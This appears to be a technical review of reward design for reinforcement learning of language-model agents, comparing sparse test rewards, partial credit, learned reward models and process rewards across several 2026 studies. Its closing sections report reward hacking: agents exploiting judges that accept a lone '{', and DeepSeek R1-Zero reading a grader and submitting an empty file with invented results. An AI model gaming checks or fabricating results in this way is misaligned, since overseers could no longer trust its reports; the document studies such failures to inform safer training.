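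A gap of 0.6 points is too small to rank the rewards. When Wu and colleagues evaluated their own agents three times on the same benchmark, the results had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points. With that much variation, the difference between two three-evaluation averages would have a standard error of 0.4 to 1.4 points, not counting random variation in training. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can also change scores by more than 0.6 points. One fine-tuned Orchard agent scored 64.3% with one harness and 62.1% with another.

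The comparison also leaves out an agent trained on tests with ordinary groups. Without it, readers can't tell how much the teacher signal or the balanced groups added to the sparse reward. Peng and colleagues write that the 69.3% agent did without outcome-verification rollouts, but their table shows that it used outcome rewards together with the teacher. The agent trained with the teacher alone scored 66.1%. They give no formula for combining the rubric-based reward with the test result, so it isn't clear whether the rubric replaced the tests or supplemented them.

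The rubric may have improved the agent's habits without helping it fix many more bugs. The judge's average score rose steadily to 0.76 during training, and its scores for writing relevant tests and acting on failures rose too. But the agent was being trained to maximise the judge's score. The researchers don't give the same judge's scores for the agent trained on the sparse reward, which might also have learned to check its work because checking helps it earn that reward.

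### An agent that ranks its own failures

Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, without a separate reward model. They trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on software tasks, with eight attempts per task, and had the model being trained compare its own failed attempts two at a time. It looked at the actions and results but not the agent's private reasoning, chose the attempt that had made more useful progress, and rated its preference as slight, clear or strong.

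A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into scores. Failures with scores close to the average received no extra reward, and the other failures received one between −0.15 and +0.15. Every success received 1. The algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, so the extra rewards stayed small even when all eight attempts failed. The largest possible advantage in such a group is about 0.17, compared with 1 for a lone success among seven failures with no extra reward.

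| Model and training steps | Verified: tests alone | Verified: with ranking | Live (Lite): tests alone | Live (Lite): with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

Adding the ranking raised scores in every comparison, by 1.1 to 2.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only two to four successes in 267 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training took about 20% longer with the ranking, but more training on tests alone did not match the results with it. The smaller model scored 33.2% after 270 steps with the ranking and 32.1% after 400 steps without it.

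Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the shuffling test, which was not run for Reagent-R. They gave the smaller model random extra rewards of the same size, and it solved 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 31.0% with rewards from tests alone. Breaking ties between failed attempts was therefore not enough to produce the gain. The content of the rankings seems to have mattered, though this control was also a single training run.

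Ranking only the successes raised the result to 32.0%, and ranking both successes and failures gave 33.1%, no better than ranking failures alone. In HERO's mathematics experiments, grading the wrong answers also helped more than grading the correct ones. Tests already mark successes as worth repeating but don't show which failure came closest.

The model made each comparison with access to a correct patch, which the agent didn't have while working. This keeps a larger model's judgements out of the reward, but some of the gain may come from the patch, and the experiments don't include a judge without it. The model's judgements agreed moderately well with those of another model, Kimi K2.5, with an F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7, though agreement declined somewhat late in training.

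How the model judges attempts may matter too. In early trials, Wu and colleagues asked the model to grade each attempt against a rubric, or to score a whole group at once, and saw no clear improvement. They did not tune either method, so this is only weak evidence against rubrics, though it is consistent with Orchard's small gain. Comparing two attempts at the same task also doesn't require a scale that is consistent across tasks.

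A learned score can help even where a working rule exists, but the gains are small compared with the possible damage. Adding SWE-RM's score or the self-rankings to the tests gained between one and three points on SWE-bench Verified. Replacing SWE-RM with a weaker reward model cut success on the other benchmarks by almost half, though that agent had no tests to correct the bad scores. None of these projects combined a poor reward model with tests, so the size of the risk for a developer with reliable tests is unknown, and best-of-n selection might not reveal the risk in advance.

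## The case for keeping the reward sparse

Developers who have reliable tests can also keep the pass-or-fail reward and change the rest of the training. Pu and colleagues argue for this approach. Their method, CANOPY, uses no reward model, partial credit or supervised fine-tuning. On AppWorld, an attempt earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every test.

### The argument for more attempts

On hard tasks, a small group of attempts often contains no successes, and earlier projects on AppWorld used groups of eight or fewer. Researchers responded by adding partial credit and step scores, which Pu and colleagues see as compensation for making too few attempts.

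The second premise concerns what the CANOPY paper calls policy drift. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, so the agent practises each one many times. With repetition, its choices become less varied, and it stops producing the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs. CANOPY takes three measures against this. A weak KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. Each batch of attempts is used for only one update, so the policy never learns from attempts by an older version of itself. The loss also gives every token in the batch equal weight. Averaging within each attempt first would give less weight to tokens in long attempts, which often include recovery from a mistake.

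The third premise is that a denser reward adds its own errors. Partial credit can reward an approach that will never pass all the tests, and step scores can be wrong. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores well on the substitute reward.

Each premise needs its own evidence. More attempts could help even if partial credit does no harm, for example.

### Results on AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified

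Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 90 steps. In each step, the agent made 32 attempts at each of the 90 tasks, or 2,880 attempts per task over the whole run. In February 2026 it reached the top of the AppWorld leaderboard, completing 86.9% of the tasks in the normal test set and 67.6% in the challenge set, which includes apps absent from training.

Those scores come from one evaluation run with up to 100 turns per task, twice the training limit. Over four runs, the trained agent averaged 83.2% and 66.1%, while the original model averaged 32.4% and 19.7% under the same limits. Training with a sparse reward can therefore greatly improve an agent's performance on tasks that take dozens of turns.

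Comparisons with other agents are weaker evidence about the reward because the agents also differ in other ways. LOOP, an earlier agent whose reward was the fraction of tests passed, completed 72.6% of the normal set. It used a larger but older model, smaller groups and a different algorithm, and its developers left out the hardest tasks.

For software repair, Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and limited groups to 16 attempts, because each attempt takes more compute. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with higher limits on turns and text.

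This second reward was not quite sparse, because a wrong patch earned 0 but an attempt that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch earned −0.2. If all 16 attempts fail and four of them produce no usable patch, GRPO gives those four an advantage of −1.73 and the other twelve +0.58. The penalty creates a learning signal in some groups with no successes, which is what people usually want from a denser reward. Pu and colleagues ran no ablations on these tasks, so nobody knows how much of the 16.6-point gain depends on the penalty.

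### Changing one ingredient at a time

The agent was retrained six times on AppWorld, each time with one change. The scores below are averages of four evaluation runs on the normal test set, with the same limits as in training.

| Version | Tasks completed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% | |
| Fraction of tests passed as the reward | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
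| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Each version had a single training run. The largest differences, of 16 or 17 points, are probably too big to be due to chance, but their causes are uncertain.

The version with groups of 8 scored lower than the full method, but it also made only 64,800 attempts in total, compared with 259,200, so its lower score reflects both smaller groups and much less experience. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal numbers of attempts the most important open check on their central claim.

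The version with two updates per batch also made twice as many updates, each from half as many attempts. Clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens, so there is little sign that outdated attempts were the problem. Yet the variety of the agent's choices collapsed, just as it did without the KL penalty. The result is a good reason to use CANOPY's settings unchanged, though it is weak evidence for the researchers' initial explanation.

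Both versions also kept the full method's learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Cheng, Xie and colleagues got the best results on mathematics problems in *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) when the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. By that rule, the agent with groups of 8 should have had half the full method's learning rate. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reports that tuning the learning rate separately for each configuration can change which method appears better.

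The small loss from partial credit amounts to three of the 168 test tasks. Pu and colleagues call the difference suggestive. They estimate that evaluation noise gives each average a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. But that estimate leaves out random variation between training runs, which moved iStar's results on WebShop by about 2.8 points. The result supports the claim that an agent with large groups can do without partial credit, but it is weak evidence that partial credit does harm.

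The experiment also doesn't show that partial credit compensates for small groups. Testing that claim would take four agents, trained with groups of 8 or 32 and with or without partial credit. If the claim is right, partial credit should help with groups of 8 and make little difference with groups of 32. Pu and colleagues trained three of these agents, but not the one with groups of 8 and partial credit.

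Partial credit also could have helped little in their main run, because groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps. After that, the uninformative groups were those in which every attempt succeeded. Partial credit based on the fraction of tests passed cannot separate those attempts either, since the fraction is 1 for all of them, but a score for the quality of the work could.

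Server reliability may matter more than the reward. If a server crashes during an attempt, a pass-or-fail reward records a failure that the agent did not cause. Before Pu and colleagues made their AppWorld servers reliable, similar training runs levelled off near 47%. Afterwards, comparable recipes reached 73% to 74%. They cannot say how much of the improvement came from removing false failures, but it is larger than any difference in the table.

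### Group size at equal cost

Cheng and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to as many as 2,048 and compared agents that had made the same total number of attempts, which is the kind of comparison CANOPY lacks. They used pass-or-fail rewards and tested on mathematics problems instead of agent tasks.

With a small budget, small groups did best because they allowed more updates. The best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. It levelled off sooner on hard problems, because very large groups use many attempts on problems that the model cannot yet solve. Larger groups still increased the share of hard problems that the model solved at least once in four tries. These results support Pu and colleagues' first premise for developers with large budgets, but the largest group the budget allows is not always best for hard tasks.

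Their results also suggest that whether a KL penalty helps depends on how hard the problems are. Combined with a bonus for varied choices, the penalty improved training on easy problems and destabilised it on hard ones. Removing the penalty lowered CANOPY's score on AppWorld by 7.0 points. This is compatible with the earlier finding because, although AppWorld is a hard benchmark, its 90 training tasks soon became easy for the agent, whose average training reward rose above 0.99.

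In other experiments too, the benefit of larger groups depended on the budget and the task. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared group sizes from 4 to 32 on mathematics and found that larger groups were preferable only when there was plenty of computation. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a search agent with three billion parameters, increasing the group size from five to eight took 46% more computing time and raised the score by 0.1 points. Reducing it from five to three lowered the score by 0.9 points.

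### Four reward densities in travel planning

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) contradict Pu and colleagues in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, concluding that "sparse-only rewards are suboptimal". Their agents work on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it obeys every commonsense rule, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and meets every user demand, such as a budget or a ban on flying.

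The researchers compared four rewards, all of which arrive at the end of the attempt:

- success only, which is 1 if the plan obeys every rule and 0 otherwise
- complete categories, which adds credit for each category in which the plan obeys every rule
- all partial scores, which also adds the fraction of rules obeyed in each category
- a curriculum, which starts with all partial scores, moves to complete categories and ends with success only

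They used groups of eight and no KL penalty, and tested each agent on 1,000 travel tasks. They also tested the agents on seven sets of factual questions that require searching Wikipedia, a task that no agent had trained on during reinforcement learning. The last column gives the average for the largest model.

| Reward | Travel: 1.5 billion parameters | Travel: 3 billion | Travel: 7 billion | Factual questions: 7 billion |
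|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| All partial scores | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Complete categories | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Curriculum | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

The verdict rests on the travel tasks, where the sparse reward never comes first and trails the best reward by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.2 points, so these gaps are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.9 standard errors. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because the agents attempted the same tasks, but chance in training adds uncertainty, and the paper reports no repeated training runs to measure it.

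A reward could also miss first place at all three sizes by chance. If all four rewards were equally good, each would do so (3/4)³ of the time, or 42%. Averaged over the three sizes, the densest reward scored 47.6%, the curriculum 47.3%, the sparse, success-only reward 47.1% and complete categories 45.7%. These results do not show that the sparse reward is worse, and it produced nearly all of the improvement by itself, raising the largest model from 19.7% to 60.9%.

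If Pu and colleagues are right, small groups should have been a problem here, but supervised fine-tuning probably prevented it. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never produced a successful plan. Afterwards, if every task had the average success rate, 44% of the smallest model's first groups would have contained both successes and failures, as would 83% of the largest model's. Good examples can replace both large groups and partial credit, at least at the start of reinforcement learning.

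For the smallest model, exploration mattered more than reward density. With the complete-categories reward, replacing plain GRPO with the exploration method ARPO raised success from 30.1% to 37.5%, a larger gain than any change of reward produced. For the two larger models, plain GRPO did better than ARPO.

Training on all partial scores, the densest reward, probably made the largest model worse at the factual questions, but the results don't show that agents consistently become less general as rewards get denser. That model's score fell from 41.9% to 36.7%, and Wu and colleagues conclude that overly dense rewards make an agent too specialised. The sparse reward also lowered the score, to 38.7%, while the reward of intermediate density raised it slightly. For the two smaller models, the densest reward did as well as the sparse one or better. Bamboogle has only 125 questions but accounts for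 44% of the largest model's 5.2-point fall, because the average gives every question set equal weight. Without Bamboogle, the fall is 3.3 points.

Their experiments also support keeping hard tasks, as Pu and colleagues recommend, but only alongside easier ones. The three-billion-parameter model succeeded on 49.9% of travel tasks after training on a mixture of difficulties, 45.3% after training only on easy tasks and 25.9% after training only on hard ones. The researchers attribute the last result to sparse rewards, but these cannot fully explain it, because all three agents used the curriculum, which begins with the densest reward.

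### Partial credit that no attempt earns

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give a condition for when a dense reward can help. Let O be the outcome, Φ a measure of progress and β its weight, so that the reward is O + βΦ. The variance of the reward within a group is

Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails, the outcome reward O is always 0, so the variance of the total reward is just β² Var(Φ). The agent therefore learns from the group only if some failed attempts make more measurable progress than others. A developer can check this before training by running the untrained agent a few times on each task.

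Partial credit would have been little help in one study of software repair. Li and Shi examined 48 tasks from SWE-bench and measured progress by the fraction of failing tests that the agent's patch fixed. Two-thirds of the tasks had a single failing test, so the fraction could only be 0 or 1. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts and never fixed even one test, so partial credit would have given all of those attempts a reward of zero.

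Dense rewards helped more in theorem proving, where the proof checker can count the goals remaining after each step. With credit for each goal removed, a four-billion-parameter model reached a 90% success rate after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 for outcome rewards alone. Both versions ended at the same success rate. Training was also more reliable with the dense reward, since one of the five runs with outcome rewards alone broke down and no other run did.

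These averages come from five runs of each version. In an earlier single run, the denser reward had shown a speed-up of 2.4 times, but it was slower when Li and Shi repeated the run with identical settings. The CANOPY and TravelPlanner comparisons may also be unreliable, because they rest on single runs and much smaller differences.

An outcome reward also does not penalise an agent for breaking a rule if the agent still completes the task, and sampling more attempts per group does not change that. When Li and Shi penalised destructive commands on TerminalBench, average violations fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, while the success rate stayed about the same, at roughly 10%. A developer who cares about such rules has to add them to the reward.

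### Testing density is not testing learned scores

The dense rewards in CANOPY and TravelPlanner both come from rules. CANOPY's reward counts tests. In TravelPlanner, a language model first converts the written itinerary into structured data, which fixed rules then check. All four rewards depend on the same conversion. These experiments therefore test whether finer grading helps, but they do not show whether a learned score does.

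Their results are still relevant to learned scores. A common argument for reward models is that they distinguish between attempts that a pass-or-fail reward would score the same. Counting the tests passed or rules met also does this, with fewer errors of judgement, but it added little. If Reagent-R's average gain of 3.6 points is real, it may come more from what Agent-RRM has learned about good research than from the finer scale.

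Li and Shi compared a rule with a learned judge for penalising the same violations in customer-service tasks. The judge was a copy of the agent's own 1.7-billion-parameter model. It caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Violations fell to 0.38 per attempt with the rule but stayed at 0.94 with the judge, and the agent trained with the judge never completed a task. Li and Shi attribute this to the judge's false reports.

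However, the rule's success rate was 33% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one completely successful run and two complete failures would give. The comparison favours the rule, but less decisively than the researchers suggest, and a larger judge might make fewer mistakes.

*RSPO* (2026) describes a compromise for agents with many turns. Dense rewards guide part of the exploration, and the final policy learns from the resulting attempts using only the outcome reward. An inaccurate dense reward can waste attempts, but it doesn't change the final policy's training objective. The drawback is that the policy learns partly from attempts it did not make, which CANOPY warns against in its second premise.

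### Paying for attempts or for a reward model

Running attempts takes up most of the time in training an agent. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), attempts took about 95% of the running time on ALFWorld. *PEARL* (2026) reports that they took 82% for an agent on SWE-bench, even with four times as many processors running attempts as updating the model. CANOPY's main run used about 2,690 GPU-hours, or 37 GPU-seconds per attempt including the updates.

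Suppose that scoring an attempt costs c times as much as making it. Then n scored attempts cost as much as n(1 + c) unscored ones, so replacing a scored group of 8 with an unscored group of 32 saves money only if c is greater than 3.

A reward model that reads each attempt once needs far less compute than that. The one that Shum and colleagues built uses about three billion parameters per token, so it would need about a fifth of the arithmetic that a 14-billion-parameter agent needs to process the same text. Reading is also faster than writing, because a model can process a finished text in parallel but has to write one token at a time. If c is 0.2, the compute used to score a group of 8 would be enough for fewer than two extra attempts. At a success rate of 5%, these would raise the chance of a mixed group from 34% to about 39%.

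A judge that investigates every step can use much more compute. At DataPRM's rate of about 21,500 tokens per verification, checking the 42.5 turns of an average AppWorld attempt would take about 900,000 tokens, roughly 80 times as many as the attempt contains. Even accounting for DataPRM's smaller size, sampling a larger group of attempts would take much less compute.

Building the reward model also costs money. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts to train theirs, over one and a half times as many as CANOPY used to train its agent. The expense makes sense for a developer who will train many agents with the same reward model, if its scores stay accurate for new agents. For a single agent, the same attempts might be better used to train the agent itself.

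When a judge scores each attempt, enlarging a group takes more compute for both generating and judging attempts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the judge's capacity limited the size of its groups.

Price alone cannot settle the choice between extra attempts and a reward model, because extra attempts can produce more successes that a test has confirmed, while a reward model's scores provide uncertain information about failed attempts. A direct comparison would give one agent larger groups of attempts and another a reward model, with the same total budget. Neither Pu and colleagues nor Shum and colleagues ran this experiment.

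### When no affordable group contains a success

The compute needed for larger groups rises steeply as success becomes rarer. The table shows the compute for one group on one task, at CANOPY's 37 GPU-seconds per attempt.

| Success rate | Attempts for an 80% chance of a mixed group | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 or 16 | 10 minutes |
| 5% | 32 | 20 minutes |
| 1% | 160 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 17 hours |
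| 0.01% | 16,000 | 7 days |

At a success rate of 0.1%, making one such group for each of AppWorld's 90 tasks would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, more than half the total for CANOPY's run.

One remedy is to keep the reward sparse but make the task easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the first part of a reference solution to a mathematics problem and has it complete the rest. A longer opening raises the chance of success, so developers can adjust its length until groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. An agent could similarly start partway through a successful trajectory, if its environment can restore that state.

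A demonstration may be necessary when the agent never tries the crucial step. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent must read an access file and request permission before it edits a protected file. Otherwise the edit has no effect, although the system reports that it worked. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed, including one that gave credit for reading the access file, because the agent never read it. A single demonstration led to complete success on new versions of the task.

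Partial credit can help when the agent makes some progress. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) show in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that the signal from a sparse reward shrinks exponentially with the number of subproblems an agent has to solve. Their method compares an attempt with a reference solution and rewards the attempt for each intermediate result it reaches. An attempt that reaches the final answer earns full credit, even if it takes a different route.

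The tests used artificial mathematics problems of three lengths, with Qwen3-1.7B as the model and Google's language model Gemini as the judge. In one of the other methods, a Gemini model checked whether each part of the reasoning was consistent, without a reference solution.

| Reward | Short problems | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Correct answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
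| Judge checks consistency | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Judge compares whole attempt with solution | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Judge compares each quarter with solution | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On short problems, the sparse reward worked well, though comparing whole attempts with the solution worked better. Another method, which rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable, reached 82.8%. On medium problems, neither the sparse reward nor the judge that only checked consistency helped much, but the judge with a solution helped a lot. On long problems, the agent also needed separate credit for each part of its attempt. A dense reward from a capable model is therefore not enough by itself. The two judges had different tasks as well as different information, so the table cannot show which difference mattered more.

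Fu and colleagues prove that the same policy is best under their reward and the sparse one, provided that some policy can solve the task every time. Without that condition, partial credit can rank a policy that never solves the task above one that sometimes does. For example, a policy that solves the task half the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.5 on average, while one that always reaches 60% of the intermediate results but never finishes earns 0.6.

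A reward model trained on test results may be least reliable on tasks that agents cannot yet solve. Shum and colleagues discarded every task that no attempt had solved, so their model was never trained to recognize which failures on such tasks come closest to success.

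## When agents exploit a learned score or are misled by it

A reward model's errors can be random or systematic. Suppose its scores for research attempts are off by 0.1 on average. If the errors are random, meaning unrelated to what the agent does, they slow learning without pushing the agent in any particular direction. If the reward model instead adds 0.1 to the score of every attempt with many citations, the error is systematic. Exploitation begins when training makes the agent add citations because they raise its score, whether or not the research improves.

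An agent can learn to exploit a reward model without any knowledge of it. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies an attempt's probability by e^(ηR), where R is its reward and η sets the size of the update, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If η is 1 and attempts with a certain habit earn an extra reward of 0.1, each update multiplies the odds of that habit by about 1.105. If the habit starts in 1% of attempts, it will be in about 91% after 69 updates. A random error of the same size lowers the odds as often as it raises them, so its effects mostly cancel.

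However, random errors can turn into biases. A fixed reward model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar text, so an error that looked random across thousands of varied attempts becomes a steady incentive once the agent writes the same kind of text every time. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number. A sound argument and an invented one can then get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

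A learned score can also mislead an agent that isn't exploiting it. In the ARBOR experiments, the holistic rating lowered the accuracy of the largest search agent, though nobody showed that the agent had learned to exploit the rating.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how exploitation grows with training. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, because judging answers at every stage would have taken too many human labels. They trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on the large model's labels. Then they optimised language models for a smaller model's score, the proxy, and tracked the large model's score as the true reward.

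The proxy reward kept rising. The true reward rose with it at first, levelled off and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

R = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the original one, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, drops to 1.1 when d is 9, and reaches zero when d is about 12.

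Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true reward. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping, because it kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not increase the true reward the policy achieved at a given distance from that point.

The experiment used single answers to instructions, and its true reward was itself a model. But the same pattern has since appeared with rewards that researchers could check. Tao and colleagues, for example, saw a learned score rise while accuracy in mathematics fell almost to zero. Agents can also fail by reaching their limit on turns or text before they finish.

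### The video-editing experiment

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent worked on four kinds of task: choosing shots (Content Selection), ordering them (Narrative Sequencing), setting where each clip starts and ends (Rough Cut), and adding sound and transitions (Fine Cut). The researchers trained it for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films, then tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from six other films.

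The outcome reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the finished work. Fixed checks against the released trailer supplied it for the first two kinds of task. For Rough Cut, the researchers combined a fixed check with the opinion of a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for Fine Cut they relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The process reward came from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged every turn three times. Each turn's advantage was

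A = A_outcome + λ × A_process

where A_process compares the turn's score with scores at the same turn number in other attempts at the task. One agent learned from outcomes alone. A second had λ fixed at 0.5. For a third, λ stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and remained there.

| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
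| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts cut off unfinished | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

(The figure of about 0.46 follows from the overall average and the number of tasks of each kind.)

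With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. By the end of training, the agent made more than three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent and ran out of budget in 44.1% of its attempts. It scored 0.482 on Content Selection, about the same as selecting every available shot (0.478).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward encouraged habits that help in moderation, such as looking at the footage, reasoning at length and correcting mistakes. These habits may have improved the edits early in training, but the agent later overused them, kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result.

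How the method compares turns may have contributed. Suppose that at turn 40 one attempt submits its edit and another inspects more frames. If the judge rates the inspection higher, training discourages the submission, although the agent must eventually submit to finish the task. The outcome reward encourages submission, but it spreads its credit over every turn in the attempt.

Decaying the weight cut the share of unfinished attempts to 6.2% and gave the best overall score. The agent kept some of the behavior it had learned from the process reward, viewing about 130 frames per attempt, compared with 84 for the outcome-only agent. On the three shorter kinds of task, the two agents scored almost the same, averaging 0.568 and 0.559. Most of the gain came from Fine Cut, where decaying the weight raised the score from 0.201 to 0.293.

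Giving every step equal credit is also likely to do the most harm on the Fine Cut tasks. The untrained agent averaged 87 turns on these tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 17% of its turns as good and 36% as bad. On the other tasks, it rated at most 12% of turns as bad.

The gain on Fine Cut is less certain than the harm from the fixed weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the outcome reward for Fine Cut during training and also scored the tests, so the agent may partly have learned to produce what that model scores highly. A fixed check, by contrast, measured the damage to Content Selection. The test set also has only 26 Fine Cut tasks, and testing each agent four times does not reduce the effect of random variation in training.

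Zhao and colleagues chose when to decay the weight after seeing the fixed-weight agent's training curves. Developers with a new task would not have those curves, and might have to train one agent until it fails to learn when the decay should happen. They also did not include an agent with a small constant weight in the comparison, which might have kept the benefits without the collapse.

### Whether a holistic score would fail the same way

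The judge in this experiment scored turns one at a time, so it could approve each extra inspection without taking into account that the attempt would run out of budget. A model that reads the whole trajectory can detect that the edit is unfinished, but it will penalise this only if it is trained or instructed to. SWE-RM, which predicts test results, should do so, and Shum and colleagues also penalise unfinished attempts directly. Orchard's rubric, however, gives most of its weight to careful checking, the kind of habit that became excessive in video editing.

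Averaging step scores over an attempt may be safer. The data-analysis agent that trained partly on DataPRM's average step scores did not collapse in this way. Extra turns raise an average only if they score above the average of the earlier turns. But the tasks also differed, so averaging may not be the reason.

The same failure can occur with a holistic score, but the remedy is harder to apply. Zhao and colleagues normalise the process scores separately before multiplying them by λ, so halving λ always halves the scores' effect. If developers instead add a holistic score to the outcome before GRPO normalises the total, a smaller λ makes no difference in groups where every attempt has the same outcome. To phase the score out gradually, they would have to normalise the two rewards separately or use a method such as RLOO.

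### Predicting which flaw an agent will exploit

Training can only teach an agent to exploit a judge's flaws if the agent happens to trigger them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses this idea to predict exploitation before training. It studies judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:".

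Lyu and colleagues define a flaw's exposure as the number of times per training step that the judge can be expected to reward it:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Training used 256 responses per step, so a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and always fools the judge has an exposure of 2.6, meaning it should fool the judge about 2.6 times per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 5.1. The agent should therefore exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge rejects it more reliably.

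To test this, the researchers needed an agent that produced such patterns often enough, but only 19 of 174,760 responses from their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of the 14 patterns they studied. They therefore fine-tuned it on correct answers mixed with the patterns, inserting each pattern into 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They varied these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled a judge.

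The main experiment consisted of 36 GRPO training runs using seven judges. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of them. Exposure also predicted the first exploited pattern in six further runs, each with only two patterns inserted into a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The model did not exploit the judge in three control runs without inserted patterns.

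A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted its resistance to exploitation. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and about two-thirds of responses to easy ones. GRPO gives rarer successes a larger advantage, so a response that the judge wrongly accepted got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. This is a problem because developers want learned scores most for hard tasks.

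The experiment covers single-turn mathematics with a small model, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Adding a rule-based reward would help, but only in some groups. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are wrong, and a judge that answers 1 or 0 accepts one that is just "{". That response gets an advantage of +2.65 for any positive judge weight λ. If one of the other seven is a real success that the judge also accepts, λ = 0.3 lowers the exploit's advantage to +0.23, which is still positive, and the real success gets +2.57.

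A judge that reads a whole trajectory is unlikely to accept a lone "{", but it also reads more text that could mislead it. Agent-RRM detected the "Cannikin" agent's false claim that the Britannica entry supported its figure. A judge that often accepted such claims would reward an agent for making them, and agents already make them without special fine-tuning.

### Agents exploit rules too

Agents can exploit rules as well as learned scores. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as processing data and searching logs, in an environment that contained shortcuts. In a task that required building and evaluating a predictive model, DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never loaded the model. It then submitted an empty file with invented results, which passed the automatic checks.

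R1-Zero used exploits like this in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards, so avoiding learned rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent won't use exploits. Thaman describes V3's later training as mainly supervised fine-tuning and notes that the comparison is observational, because the two models differ in everything after pretraining.

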